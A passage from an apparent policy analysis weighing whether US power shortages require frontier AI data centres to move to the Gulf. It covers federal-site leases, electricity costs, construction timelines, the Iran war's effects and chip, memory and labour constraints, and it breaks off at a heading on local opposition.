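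| Site | Selected companies | Planned power | Latest reported stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idaho National Laboratory | None identified | Left to applicants | Applications open since September 2025 |
| Oak Ridge, Tennessee | None | None | Proposals turned down for now, August 2026 |
| Paducah, Kentucky | Brookfield and NextEra | 1.8 GW campus, 2 GW of gas, up to 2.6 GW of batteries | Partnership announced July 2026 |
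| Savannah River, South Carolina | Amentum | 1 GW data center, 2 GW of on-site generation | Lease talks, July 2026 |

Reports on the four sites describe applications, selections and negotiations, but no data center construction.

Idaho has the most land on offer, about 44,000 acres. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Seeks Proposals for AI Data Centers, Energy Projects* (2025) gives priority to projects that use new energy technology, such as advanced reactors and enhanced geothermal systems. Applicants must pay for everything and arrange their own grid connections for new power plants. Under the lease stages described in Mondaq's *DOE opportunity to lease INL land for AI data centers*, the developer first completes permits, financing and design and orders the equipment with the longest waits, then spends one to two years on construction, so most of the slow steps are left to the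 developer.

The Department of Energy offered two tracts at Oak Ridge, of 95 and 150 acres. It received proposals by the December 2025 deadline, but Pounds reports in *DOE dialing back data-center investment in Oak Ridge* that it is turning them down for now to concentrate on leases at Paducah and at Portsmouth, Ohio. A spokesman did not rule out data centers at Oak Ridge later. If the department is turning the proposals down because it lacks staff time, staffing could limit how many federal sites can proceed at once.

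Brookfield is to develop a data center campus at Paducah, a former uranium enrichment site, and NextEra is to build the power plant and batteries, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces Partnership to Expand Reliable, Affordable Energy Access* (2026). The private investment exceeds $100 billion. The department asked for offers in November 2025 and named the companies in July 2026. Those eight months were twice as long as xAI needed to install its first 100,000 GPUs in Memphis. The department expects construction to finish in 2031.

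The department also expects Paducah's generation and storage to exceed the campus's needs and supply the surplus to the grid. When the grid needs power most, that surplus would depend on the batteries. At PJM's ratings, 2 GW of combined-cycle gas counts as 1.5 GW of accredited capacity, which is less than the campus's 1.8 GW. If the batteries can run for four hours, they would add almost 1.5 GW. Paducah's local utility is outside PJM, so its ratings will differ.

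World Nuclear News' *Amentum selected for Savannah River AI project* (2026) reports that Amentum plans to power the project with gas at first and move to advanced nuclear power later. The National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of the Energy Department that maintains nuclear weapons, chose the company to negotiate a lease in phases. The new reactors are unlikely to arrive before 2030, so the project would depend on gas during the period that matters for the claim that frontier training must move abroad.

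### Portsmouth, the largest federal project

The Portsmouth site near Piketon, Ohio, which was not among the four, has by far the largest project. SoftBank's SB Energy has leased the campus to OpenAI for 20 years and contracted to provide 8,024 MW in phases from 2028 to 2032. When OpenAI joined in August 2026, the partners planned six years of construction, according to Shillcock (2026) in *OpenAI joins data center venture at former nuclear enrichment site*.

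Satellite images from late October and early November show cleared ground near the first two buildings but no foundations. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Route 23, Ohio*, an advisory firm's reading of company and regulatory filings, lists what else the project still needs:

- SB Energy counts on about 9.2 GW of gas generation that nobody has yet financed or built. The money is supposed to come from a partnership between the United States and Japan, but SB Energy had no agreement with either government about funding the plants.
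- One 1.77 GW gas plant has hearings before Ohio's power siting board in December 2026 and January 2027. A 5 GW plant had not reached the application stage in mid-November.
- Nobody had applied to build the gas pipeline by November 12.
- A planned 765,000-volt transmission line is further along, but the settlement for it still depends on a PJM study.

SB Energy says it has access to turbine reservations that fit its schedule. In November, however, SoftBank took a $3.7 billion charge to withdraw from some power equipment reservations.

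If the phases opened at an even pace, about 4.8 GW would be running by the end of 2030, more than nuclear power is likely to contribute nationwide. Gas turbines would supply this power, so it is part of the total for gas, not an addition to it. Paducah and Portsmouth together need about 11 GW of gas plants, more than half of what GE Vernova, the largest turbine manufacturer, planned to produce in 2026.

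### Which delays federal land removes

Supporters of federal sites often treat permits as the main obstacle. Leasing from the Energy Department simplifies acquiring land because the developer deals with a single owner. It may also make some site studies unnecessary. The NuScale tract in Idaho, for example, already has the geological and environmental data that a reactor project needs.

Building on federal land can require an extra review. A data center on private land needs an assessment under the National Environmental Policy Act only if it depends on federal permits, funding or land. A lease from the Energy Department is a federal decision, so the law applies unless the department can use an exclusion. The department must also consider historic places and endangered species. One of the two tracts at Oak Ridge includes 83 acres of a national historical park, on the site of a plant that enriched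 uranium for atomic bombs.

| Step | Private land | Energy Department site |
|---|---|---|
| Acquiring land | Purchase or lease from each owner | One federal lease |
| Federal environmental review | Often unnecessary | Required, unless an exclusion applies |
| Local zoning | Applies | May not apply, depending on the site and lease |
| Air permit for gas plants | Required | Required |
| State approval of plants or utility service | Depends on the state | Still required in Ohio and Kentucky |
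| Pipeline approval | Required for a new pipeline | Required for a new pipeline |
| Grid study | Required for a grid connection | Required for a grid connection |

Kentucky's utility commission still has to approve the agreement to supply power to Paducah. Ohio's siting board, not the Energy Department, will decide on the gas plants at Portsmouth. Federal officials can speed up their own decisions but have much less control over these state ones.

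Changes to permitting don't supply turbines, transformers, electricians or financing. The gas plants planned for Portsmouth lack both money and state approval, so even if Ohio approved all of them tomorrow, SB Energy's partners would still have to pay for and build them. According to SemiAnalysis, supply-chain problems disrupt the schedules of power projects in PJM nearly as often as permitting does. The permits that delay those projects are often state permits, which a federal lease doesn't replace.

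### The case for using federal land anyway

Reusing old industrial sites can save years of work on the grid. Uranium enrichment plants used enormous amounts of electricity, and the power lines that served them are still there. SB Energy attributes some of the spare transmission capacity at Portsmouth to the closure of the old plant. The Department of Energy says Paducah also has transmission capacity, along with water and fiber connections. A private developer would value the same features at a closed steelworks or coal plant, but few private sites can support several gigawatts.

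The Energy Department can also authorize certain research and demonstration reactors without an NRC license, although a reactor that sells power commercially normally needs one. In August 2026, the department gave 13 more projects a prioritized route to its authorization, according to Idaho National Laboratory's *NRIC selects new Nuclear Energy Launch Pad participants to boost nuclear energy* (2026). This could help companies test new designs sooner, which matters more for the 2030s than for the current shortage.

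Security is a reason to use federal land even if doing so saves no time. IFP expects the most powerful AI models to become targets for foreign governments, and thinks developers lack the expertise and often the incentive to defend them. American intelligence agencies can respond more easily to an attack on a data center in the United States than to an attack on one abroad. A federal site such as Savannah River already has guards and restricted access. Still, many of the defenses IFP recommends belong inside the data center, so a well-protected building on private land could provide much of the same benefit. IFP's argument is therefore stronger for choosing American sites over Gulf ones than for choosing federal land over private land.

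A determined administration could probably move faster than the Energy Department has so far. It could assign more staff to leases, complete environmental studies before choosing a developer, and promise to buy computing from the site, which would help developers finance it. None of these steps requires new technology. But developers would have to trust that the government's priorities will last, and Oak Ridge went from a promoted site to a rejected one in ten months.

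Building on federal land also doesn't guarantee local consent. Rhea Data has applied to build a four-million-square-foot data center and a gas plant on public land near Boise, Idaho. Dawson (2026) reports in *4 million square foot data center proposed on public land near Boise* that the plan has already drawn opposition from a prominent environmental group. Both counties around Oak Ridge are adopting two-year moratoriums on data centers. These don't apply within the city of Oak Ridge, which has its own zoning rules, but they limit a developer's choice of private land nearby. Opponents can also challenge a federal project through its environmental review, which they might not be able to do if the same data center were on private land.

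## Whether Gulf sites get power sooner or more cheaply

A developer that cannot get turbines, batteries or a federal lease quickly enough in the United States gains from moving to Abu Dhabi only if power arrives sooner there. Premise 4 of the necessity claim is that Gulf states can supply the missing power by the time developers need it. The advantage claim requires only that Gulf power arrives sooner or costs less than American power.

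### The same data center in two countries

*Does the UAE Have an Advantage in Building Data Centers?*, by the AI policy research organization GovAI, compares the total cost of building and operating a hypothetical 100 MW data center in the United States and the UAE. It finds that the totals are similar, although individual costs differ between the two countries.

| Part of the comparison | Country with the advantage |
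|---|---|
| Energy costs | United States |
| Natural environment | United States |
| Established data center industry | United States |
| Cost of constructing the building | UAE |
| Permitting delays | UAE |
| Total cost | About equal |
| Time to connect a very large site to the grid | Not in the model |

GovAI calls these estimates provisional because public data are sparse and no company had yet built a data center of 100 MW or more in the UAE. The model omits grid connection times, partly because data are lacking. Slow connections are the main reason people give for building outside the United States, so the study can show whether the UAE is cheaper but not whether it is faster.

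If the totals are roughly right, lower costs do not explain why American hyperscalers are interested in the UAE. GovAI suggests other reasons, including subsidies, an expectation that costs will fall, business opportunities that come with investing there, and a wish to hedge against delays in the US.

Total capital costs are plausibly similar in the UAE and the US because most of the money goes on equipment that costs about the same everywhere. Computing equipment makes up 70–80% of a data center's capital cost, according to estimates that Phillips-Robins and colleagues cite. If the building, power systems and cooling cost 20% less in the UAE, the developer would save 4–6% of the total.

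### Comparing electricity prices

GovAI finds that energy is cheaper in the United States, but the press often claims that it is cheaper in the Gulf. Intelligent CIO, a trade magazine, puts Middle Eastern electricity at 5 to 6 cents per kWh and the American average at 9 to 15 cents. *Datacenters in the Desert* (2025), a study of the cost and emissions of running AI models in different places, uses 7.7 cents for the UAE and 10.9 cents for Texas.

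A fair comparison uses the prices large customers pay in the Gulf and the US. A large data center usually pays less per kWh than a shop or a home because it takes power at high voltage and uses it steadily, so the utility spends less on local wires for each kWh it sells. Oxford Economics' *Why Gulf cities are strongly positioned to scale* puts industrial tariffs in Riyadh and Abu Dhabi at about 5 to 7 cents per kWh. For American data centers on the grid, Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate 7.5 cents, and Newkirk and colleagues used 5.5 cents for Houston.

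These ranges overlap, so a developer in Houston may pay no more than one in Abu Dhabi. The Texas price in *Datacenters in the Desert* is about twice the Houston figure, probably because it is an average that includes smaller customers. The press claim that Gulf power costs half as much seems to come from comparing a Gulf industrial tariff with a broad American average.

Even if Gulf power were cheaper, the savings would be small. In the Carnegie model, saving one cent per kWh is worth about $59 million over the life of a 100 MW American site. A Gulf site that paid 2 cents less would save about $118 million, roughly the value of opening two months earlier in the same model.

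Gulf tariffs may also be a poor guide to what a new gigawatt campus would pay. Oxford Economics attributes part of the low price to generous energy subsidies. If a government sold power to a 5 GW campus for one cent per kilowatt-hour less than it cost to supply, the subsidy would be about $438 million a year at full load. MENA TECH reports that Abu Dhabi plans a data center tariff that may let large users choose their mix of renewable and conventional power. If that tariff covers the full cost of new power plants, data centers could pay more than existing factories do.

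Alshehri, AlFattani and colleagues at KAPSARC, a Saudi energy research center, found that most of the cost savings for a data center in Saudi Arabia come as it moves from partial to steady use. This favors training, which runs steadily for months.

### Heat and cooling

The electricity price leaves out the extra power a hot site needs for cooling. Temperatures in Abu Dhabi reach 50°C, according to *The Environmental Cost of Digital Sovereignty* (2026). That study models a small cluster of 1,024 GPUs in the UAE with a PUE (total power divided by the power used for computing) of 1.80. Phillips-Robins and colleagues assume 1.15 for American sites.

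Multiplying the electricity price by PUE gives the electricity cost of each kWh used by computing equipment. In Houston, at 5.5 cents per kWh and a PUE of 1.15, that cost is 6.3 cents. The table shows how low an Emirati site's average PUE would have to be to match the two American prices.

| Price in the UAE | PUE needed to match Houston at 5.5 cents | PUE needed to match the Carnegie price of 7.5 cents |
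|---|---|---|
| 5 cents | 1.26 | 1.72 |
| 6 cents | 1.05 | 1.43 |
| 7 cents | Impossible | 1.23 |

The UAE could undercut a typical American site on power costs if it charged 5 or 6 cents per kilowatt-hour and kept its data centers efficient. It would struggle to undercut a good Texas site at any price in the range. At a PUE of 1.80, its power would cost more than at either American site, even at 5 cents.

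But a PUE of 1.80 looks high for a new AI campus. Epoch AI expects the first phase of Stargate UAE, which its builders describe as a 1 GW computing cluster, to need 1.4 GW in total. That implies a PUE of about 1.4, presumably at peak load. Texas is also hot, and Epoch AI's *Changelog* estimates that 200 MW of computing at Abilene needed about 300 MW for the whole facility. So the difference between the two sites on the hottest days may be small.

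Heat has little effect on a developer's profits. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a 100 MW site costs $60 million more over its life in the American climate than in a cool place like Finland, which is about a ninth of the cost of a year's delay. But heat also reduces how much computing a fixed power supply can run. If 5 GW is the Abu Dhabi campus's entire supply, it could run about 3.6 GW of computing at a peak PUE of 1.4 and 2.8 GW at 1.8.

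Operators can save electricity by cooling with evaporating water, but water is scarce in the UAE, which gets 42% of its drinking water from desalination. The modeled cluster would use 34.3 million liters a year. At the same rate, 100,000 GPUs would use about 3.3 billion liters a year.

### Construction in Texas, Indiana and Abu Dhabi

The dates on which actual sites opened are better evidence about speed than general claims about approvals.

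| Site | Construction began | First large block of power | Latest stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stargate Abilene, Texas | About mid-2024 | 147 MW after 13 months | 824 MW of IT power on November 1, 2026 |
| New Carlisle, Indiana | About mid-2024 | 500 MW by June 2025 | 1,037 MW of IT power in November 2026 |
| Stargate UAE, Abu Dhabi | May 2025 | 200 MW expected by the end of 2026 | First phase of 1.4 GW expected in January 2028 |
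| Humain and other Saudi projects | Varies | None reported | Under construction in spring 2026 |

OpenAI had 147 MW running at Abilene thirteen months after the project started, but the site then fell behind. In April 2026 it had only about 200 MW of computing running, and Epoch AI moved its estimate for the last two buildings from July to November. Cleanview's *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More* reports that the third and fourth buildings, which the developer had planned to finish in March 2026, were still not online in June. Progress then resumed, and Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* gives 824 MW of IT power on November 1.

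Amazon started building New Carlisle for Anthropic at around the same time. It finished the first 500 MW in June 2025 and passed 1 GW of total power in March 2026, after about 21 months. By then, according to Cleanview, New Carlisle had five times Abilene's capacity. The gap between two American sites started at around the same time can therefore be much larger than the average gap between the United States and the UAE.

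The U.S. Department of Commerce announced the groundbreaking for the first gigawatt in Abu Dhabi on May 15, 2025. By October, G42 said construction was ahead of schedule and that it had bought all the equipment with long delivery times, Informa Connect reports. In March 2026, EnterpriseAM reported that the first 200 MW was due in mid-2026. By June, the expected date had moved to the end of the year, according to TradeArabia's *Largest AI campus outside of US to open in Abu Dhabi* (2026). EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services* still described the 200 MW as expected in late October.

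OpenAI originally promised this capacity for 2026, so it could still arrive on time. If it opens on the last day of 2026, it will have taken 19.5 months. Abilene needed 13 months for a slightly smaller first phase, and New Carlisle had more than twice as much power after about a year.

The gap is smaller for the whole first phase. Epoch AI's median estimate for all 1.4 GW in Abu Dhabi is January 2028, about 32 months after groundbreaking, and its optimistic estimate is the third quarter of 2027. New Carlisle had about 1.24 GW of total capacity after roughly 29 months. If Stargate UAE meets its schedule, it will have grown about as fast as a leading American site, even though the UAE has no experience of building at this scale. Capacity's *Gigawatts for GenAI* (2026) puts all the operating data centers in the UAE at just over 370 MW in February 2026, less than a third of the IT power now at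 xAI's Colossus 2.

Saudi Arabia has made less visible progress so far. Humain, an AI company backed by the Saudi sovereign wealth fund, plans more than 6 GW of computing capacity and says construction is on schedule, according to *مشروعات مراكز البيانات الخليجية تمضي قدماً رغم مخاطر الحرب* (2026), an article in the Saudi business newspaper Al-Eqtisadiah. In September, Humain was seeking an initial $2.5 billion from investors. *The Environmental Cost of Digital Sovereignty* reports that Humain has bought 18,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips. If these are similar to the GB200, they would need about 53 MW at peak, less than 1% of the planned capacity.

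In spring 2026, Latitude Media's *Trump called renewables a security threat* described all the large Gulf projects announced in 2025 as still under construction. They include a 500 MW data center that xAI plans in Saudi Arabia.

### What a Gulf government can speed up

A Gulf government controls many of the decisions that slow American projects. It can assign a large site, approve construction, direct the state utility to supply it with power and help pay for the project. Tim Fist of the Institute for Progress told Transformer that the UAE and Saudi Arabia have a record of building power plants quickly and would probably build the next ten well too.

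Some of the evidence for fast connections concerns much smaller customers. EnterpriseAM reports that Dubai can connect commercial projects of up to 150 kW within five days. A 1 GW campus needs more than 6,000 times as much power and may require new plants and transmission lines. Abu Dhabi's utility, Taqa, plans $10.9 billion of upgrades, which suggests its grid also needs a lot of work.

Developers in the Gulf also have fewer ways to get power. In Texas, a company can buy from the grid, contract with an independent power plant or build its own. Chambers' *Power Generation, Transmission and Distribution 2026* (2026), a legal guide, explains that Middle Eastern rules generally do not let companies contract directly with independent power plants. A data center must buy from the regulated grid or generate its own electricity, which Abu Dhabi allows under a license. Dealing with a single state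 supplier can save time when the government supports the project, but the developer has few alternatives if that supplier is late.

The government does not control the factories that make turbines and transformers, and Gulf power plants rely on many of the same manufacturers as American ones. By October 2025, G42 had bought the equipment with long delivery times for the first gigawatt, but a developer ordering large gas turbines now for the other 4 GW would join the same queue as American customers.

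Developers also need U.S. export licenses to send advanced AI chips to the UAE or Saudi Arabia, a step that American projects avoid. The May 2025 agreement set a yearly import quota for the UAE, which makes approval more predictable but leaves it dependent on relations between the two governments. In return, the UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China and invest in American data centers, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026).

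A delay in licensing chips costs as much as an equally long delay in getting power. If delay is as expensive in Abu Dhabi as in Carnegie's model for the US, a 200 MW block that had power but waited three months for chips would lose about $356 million.

### Why Carnegie ranks the UAE and the United States highest

Phillips-Robins and colleagues modeled the finances of a 100 MW data center in each of ten countries. Leaving aside the war with Iran, the UAE ranked first and the United States second, both well ahead of Germany, which ranked last. A site in the UAE was worth 3.5% more over its life than one in the United States, a difference of about $350 million on a value of roughly $10 billion.

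Both countries rank highly mainly because they build quickly. The model assumes that a project takes 22 months from approval to first operation in the UAE and 24 months in the United States, compared with 34 in the United Kingdom and 42 in Germany. Each figure is the average for a site that waits for a grid connection and one that starts on its own gas generators. The figures exclude early planning and site selection, which companies rarely disclose.

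A two-month lead probably doesn't explain the whole $350 million advantage. Even a three-month delay costs only about half that much, so taxes, building costs or other differences must account for much of the rest. GovAI found similar costs, which makes the remaining advantage less certain.

The American average also combines two kinds of site. In Epoch AI's records, those that generated most of their power on site took an average of 13 months to open their first phase, and those that relied on the grid took 25. Phillips-Robins and colleagues raised these figures to 18 and 30 months because queues have grown and the records may overrepresent unusually fast projects. An American developer who builds gas generators on site could therefore expect power four months sooner than the UAE's average, though an Emirati developer who did the same might also beat that average.

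There is much less evidence for the UAE than for the US, where the estimate draws on 20 projects. The UAE estimate depends largely on Epoch AI's analysis of Stargate UAE, which had not opened. Phillips-Robins and colleagues have moderate to high confidence in their American estimate but moderate to low confidence in the others.

Small changes in timing would alter the ranking. The United States would rank first if its projects opened nine months sooner, and fifth if they opened a year later. The ranking describes typical projects in favorable places such as Texas, not the slowest American markets, and a frontier developer can choose where to build.

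Carnegie's results somewhat support the advantage claim, at least for the period before the war. They count against the necessity claim, because the American site remains worth billions of dollars even with an extra year's delay.

### How much capacity the Gulf could add

The announced targets for the Abu Dhabi campus and Humain total more than 11 GW, and MEED's *Abu Dhabi plans estimated 10GW data centre capacity* gives an estimated 10 GW for Abu Dhabi alone. But announcements are a poor guide to what will be running by 2030. Patel and colleagues forecast more than 6 GW for the whole Middle East by then.

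The full 11 GW would cover only 15–24% of an American grid shortfall of 45 to 72 GW, and 6 GW would cover 8–13%. The actual contribution would be smaller because some of the computing is for local users. G42 keeps a fifth of the chips in the UAE's quota, and Oracle's chairman, Larry Ellison, has said the first gigawatt can serve every government agency and commercial institution in the country.

A single American program, OpenAI's Stargate, is planned at a similar size. In April 2026, Epoch AI projected that Stargate's US sites would exceed 9 GW by 2029. Only 0.3 GW was running at the time, but six more sites were under construction. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* warns that financing, equipment and local opposition could still delay them.

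At full capacity, the Abu Dhabi campus could use as much power as a quarter of the UAE's current demand, according to *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (Zanon, 2026). A constant 5 GW is 43,800 GWh a year, which implies that current demand is about 175,000 GWh. Wood Mackenzie, an energy consultancy, expects national demand to reach 225,000 GWh by 2040, an increase of about 50,000 GWh. The campus would use almost 90% of that increase, which suggests that the forecast does not assume a full 5 GW campus.

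By comparison, 5 GW is about 0.4% of the rated capacity of American power plants. National capacity does not help a developer whose local grid is full, but the size of the US system gives American companies many more places to look. The UAE has to build most of the campus's power supply specifically for it. Electricity demand in the UAE also peaks in summer, when the data centers need the most cooling, so planners cannot count on much idle capacity then.

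Even before the war, Epoch AI expected the Gulf to host at most about 10% of the world's AI data centers. The region has abundant energy for its small population, but it accounts for only about 2% of the world economy and has a limited workforce.

A single 5 GW campus was attractive because one training run could use several gigawatts there. Since the war, however, the UAE has been reconsidering whether to put so much capacity in one place.

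### What the war with Iran changed

The war began in February 2026 and largely closed the Strait of Hormuz, the only sea route out of the Persian Gulf. Epoch AI's *What does the war in Iran mean for AI?* (2026) estimates that the closure disrupted 20% of the world's supply of liquefied natural gas (LNG), which is gas chilled for transport by ship. Gas prices in Europe and Asia rose by about 70%.

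American gas prices stayed stable. The United States produces more gas than it uses, and its export terminals were already at full capacity, so foreign buyers could not buy more American gas in the short run. A data center in Texas with its own gas plant was therefore protected from the shortage. New export terminals could weaken that protection over time.

The effect on electricity in the UAE is less obvious. *The Environmental Cost of Digital Sovereignty* reports that the country gets 68.3% of its electricity from gas and 22.9% from nuclear power. Closing the strait blocks exports, but it does not by itself cut off gas to Emirati power plants and could leave more gas for domestic use. Damage to gas fields and processing plants is a greater danger to the power supply, and Iran struck oil and gas facilities in the region.

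Phillips-Robins and colleagues cite an estimate that the price of war insurance in the Gulf rose nineteen-fold, to 5% of the insured value. In their own scenarios, they assume much lower yearly premiums of 0.5% of a data center's capital cost in a short war and 1% in a prolonged one. At those rates, insuring the $30 billion first phase in Abu Dhabi would cost $150 million or $300 million a year.

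For 1 GW of computing at constant full load, this is equivalent to an extra 1.7 or 3.4 cents per kWh. Even the lower premium would cancel most of a 2-cent discount on electricity. A hyperscaler could self-insure, but it would then bear the loss if an attack destroyed the chips.

Phillips-Robins and colleagues also modeled delays and higher building costs from disrupted shipping. "Non-IT costs" in the table cover buildings, electrical systems and cooling.

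| Scenario | Delay | Increase in non-IT costs | Value of an Emirati site compared with an American one |
|---|---|---|---|
| No war | None | None | 3.5% higher |
| Short war | 6 months | 10% | 1.7% lower |
| Prolonged war | 1 year | 20% | 7.8% lower |

In the prolonged-war scenario, the UAE falls from first place to sixth. It goes from 3.5% higher to 7.8% lower, a drop of 11.3 percentage points, which is about twice the drop a year's delay causes for an American site. Insurance and construction costs therefore account for roughly as much of the UAE's drop as the delay does. Phillips-Robins and colleagues consider these results highly uncertain because good data on the war's effects are scarce.

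The first 200 MW in Abu Dhabi has slipped by about six months from the date reported in March, similar to the delay in the short-war scenario. The war is a likely cause. It disrupted the ports of Jebel Ali and Fujairah, which handle construction materials, and may make it harder to recruit engineers. However, large data centers often open late even without a war.

The later phases face more disruption. Officials now expect to spread the remaining 4 GW across the UAE instead of building it all on one campus, according to four of Reuters' sources. They are also considering underground buildings, air defenses and more backup power. The Straits Times reports that the first phase will continue with some modifications, and that Reuters could not determine how the changes would affect costs or dates. G42 says work is progressing as planned.

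Spreading the sites out would make each one easier to power but would require more grid connections. It would also remove the original plan's main advantage for a single very large training run. A developer can link several sites by fiber, but it can do that in the United States too.

An attack could also take existing data centers offline for a long time, even if they still had power. Iranian strikes damaged two Amazon data centers in the UAE and one in Bahrain in March, and Amazon's cloud services in the region were still disrupted in September. The Baker Institute (2026), a policy research center in Houston, expects the region to remain prominent in AI despite the war.

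### Other countries that have power

If a shortfall in the US grid forced some frontier training abroad, developers would still need a reason to choose the Gulf over other possible destinations.

*Moving bits instead of watts* (Qu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) models where data centers could go if they cannot get timely connections at home. It estimates construction costs in more than 4,000 regions, accounting for power, water, land and fiber connections, then uses a model of 149 countries to find locations that would minimize both total costs and delayed capacity in 2030.

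If countries relied only on expanding their local power systems, 10–15% of the world's data center capacity would still face delays in 2030. Building in better locations could bring more than 95% of that delayed capacity online. Between 45% and 47% of the capacity that moves comes from the United States. These model results support the idea that US power limits can make foreign sites attractive.

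Canada receives the most relocated capacity, 46.7% if AI demand grows slowly and 29.3% if it grows quickly, because of its hydropower, cold climate and cheap land. Norway receives another 17.8% in the slow case. The Arabian Peninsula is also among the preferred locations, and the Middle East becomes more important under fast growth, when the best Nordic sites fill up.

These results show where a planner trying to minimize costs would build, which may differ from where companies can get permits and power. The construction costs also leave out servers and AI chips, so the 44–47% savings that Qu and colleagues report apply to a minority of a data center's total cost. A company might reasonably pay more to stay in the United States.

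In Carnegie's ranking, Finland, Canada and India would all become more attractive than the United States if American projects took another year, as would the UAE. Phillips-Robins and colleagues gave Finland, Canada and India no war premium. Even in their short-war scenario, the UAE falls slightly behind the United States if American projects keep to their normal schedule.

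## Which shortage limits American AI capacity through 2030

Premise 5 of the necessity claim is that power is the binding constraint on American AI capacity. Building in the Gulf adds to that capacity only if power runs out before chips or money do.

### How to recognize a binding constraint

The clearest evidence of which shortage limits capacity is what sits idle. Chips in a warehouse mean that powered buildings are short, while empty racks in powered buildings point to a shortage of chips. The effect of adding a little more of one input is also evidence. If a company fills an extra powered building immediately, it already had the chips and was short of buildings.

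Prices are weaker evidence. Power equipment costs so little compared with chips that its price could double without stopping a project. A rising price therefore shows that an input is scarce, but not that it limits what companies build. A premium for early delivery is more informative, because a buyer who pays it usually expects to have everything else ready.

Companies' statements about shortages warrant some caution. A cloud company that blames a chip shortage may want its supplier to build more factories, and one that blames the grid may want faster permits or cheaper power. Two companies can also face different shortages at the same time.

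### From unplugged chips to missing chips

The best-known evidence for premise 5 is a remark that Microsoft chief executive Satya Nadella made on a podcast in late 2025. Techzine's *Satya Nadella* quotes him as saying that the biggest issue was power, or more exactly finishing buildings fast enough close to power, and that otherwise Microsoft "may actually have a bunch of chips sitting in inventory". TechRadar's *You may actually have a bunch of chips sitting in inventory* presents this as an admission that Microsoft already had such chips. It also quotes him as saying that he was short of "warm shells", not chips. A warm shell is a finished building with power and other infrastructure in place, so a late transformer or a shortage of electricians can delay one as easily as a shortage of power plants.

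Within months, others in the industry were describing a shortage of chips rather than power. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most advanced AI chips, had asked cloud companies whether they would have enough power. According to Stratechery's *TSMC Risk*, its chief executive, C.C. Wei, said in early 2026 that they had replied that they started working on power five or six years earlier and that TSMC's silicon was now the bottleneck. These customers had a reason to say this, because they wanted more chips. But SemiAnalysis' *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* reached the same conclusion in March 2026, finding that hyperscalers would have spent even more if factories could have made enough processors and memory.

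Microsoft's later results show a general shortage of working computers. On its July 2026 earnings call, Microsoft said that demand for its Azure cloud service still exceeded capacity, and that it had brought some new capacity online early and sold it quickly. *Nadella sets a condition for the AI boom on CNN* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Microsoft was so short of computing capacity that it served its own Copilot assistant before Azure customers.

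Microsoft spent $41 billion on capital projects that quarter, about two-thirds of it on short-lived assets, mainly processors. It would have had little reason to buy so many if it already had many sitting idle, so the stockpile Nadella feared probably never grew large.

Buildings may still have been late. *Microsoft's stock rises on solid earnings and revenue beat* (Wheatley, 2026) reports that Azure grew 48% in the following quarter despite delays at some outside providers. Microsoft had expected in July to spend more than $50 billion, but it spent $45.2 billion. Late deliveries could explain the difference, but so could a change in when leases began.

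### Processors and memory

An AI chip combines a processor, stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and an advanced package that joins them. Epoch AI found that the four largest designers of AI chips used over 90% of the world's supply of HBM and of the leading packaging method in 2025, measured by value. They could get little more of either by outbidding other industries, so further growth depended on new factories.

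AI processors had more room to grow by taking manufacturing capacity from other customers, but that room is shrinking. The Decoder's *AI chips are pushing everything else off TSMC's most advanced production lines* reports that Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD are all moving to TSMC's N3 manufacturing process in 2026. AI chips should take about 86% of N3 capacity by 2027, so taking the rest would increase their supply by only about a sixth. SemiAnalysis, whose research the article summarizes, expected in March that TSMC would need at least two more years to build enough capacity.

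HBM needs about three times as much factory capacity per bit as ordinary memory, so making more of it leaves less capacity for other products. Wheatley reports that Microsoft's sales of devices and Windows licenses fell 22%, which Nadella attributed to higher computer prices caused by memory and storage costs.

Memory companies expect the shortage to last. Micron forecast in June that supply would stay tight beyond 2027 and signed $100 billion of customer agreements (Li, 2026, *Micron says AI memory shortage will outlast 2027*). The head of SK Hynix expects 2027 to be the worst year and the shortage to last until about 2030 (Roach, 2026, *SK Hynix says 2027 will be the 'worst year' for memory shortage*). In November, the head of Taiwan's Team Group, who warned that "even money can't buy goods", expected the shortage to be worst through mid-2027 and thought supply was unlikely to match demand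 before late 2028 (Herbst, 2026, *Memory chip CEO warns 2027 shortage will be so bad*).

All three companies benefit when customers believe the shortage will last, and SK Hynix's forecast came on the day its shares began trading in New York. *Memory shortage could turn into a glut by 2028 as chipmakers expand* (Wang, 2026) reports that some investors worry memory makers are building too much capacity. *Beyond the Memory Cycle* (Howell, 2026) also raises the risk of later overcapacity. The shortage is much less in doubt for 2027 than for later years.

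### Equipment and workers

Electrical equipment is scarce enough to delay the opening of a finished building. *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled* (Knuhtsen, Barkin and Ontiveros, 2026) reports waits of three to five years for one type of bushing, a small part without which a manufacturer cannot deliver a large transformer. GE Vernova, Hitachi Energy and Mitsubishi Electric have sold their main lines three to four years ahead. New factories take two to three years to build. Hitachi Energy announced one in South Boston, Virginia, in September 2025 and doesn't expect to open it until 2028.

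Large companies avoid much of this by ordering before construction starts. Suppliers of on-site power systems now commonly ask for 10–15% of the price upfront to hold a place in the queue, which favors buyers with cash. Some American developers also buy from Chinese manufacturers, though few admit it. Knuhtsen and colleagues think xAI probably uses transformers or circuit breakers from the Chinese company Sieyuan. They found that waits had stabilized over the past year but were still longer than a year for most critical equipment.

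Labor is also short. Holbrook and colleagues cite a SemiAnalysis model that projects a shortage of 288,000 workers in the data center industry in 2027. Electricians account for about 30% of the hours worked on site, and the model projects that their share will approach 40% by 2030.

Building a power plant on site adds to the demand for workers. A large combined-cycle gas plant needs about 500 construction workers per gigawatt at its peak. That is a fifth to a quarter of the peak workforce on a gigawatt campus, which implies a total of 2,000 to 2,500 workers. Combined-cycle plants also need boilermakers, and the US has only 10,200. Piston-engine plants don't need boilermakers, but building them takes electricians the data center also needs.

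Labor shortages can delay a project, but companies have more ways to respond to them than to a full chip factory. Companies are paying higher wages and housing workers on site in Abilene, Texas. They can also assemble electrical and cooling systems in factories, which cuts the hours licensed electricians spend on site by about 85%, so the electricians needed for one conventional site could cover more than six built this way.

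### Local opposition and moratoria

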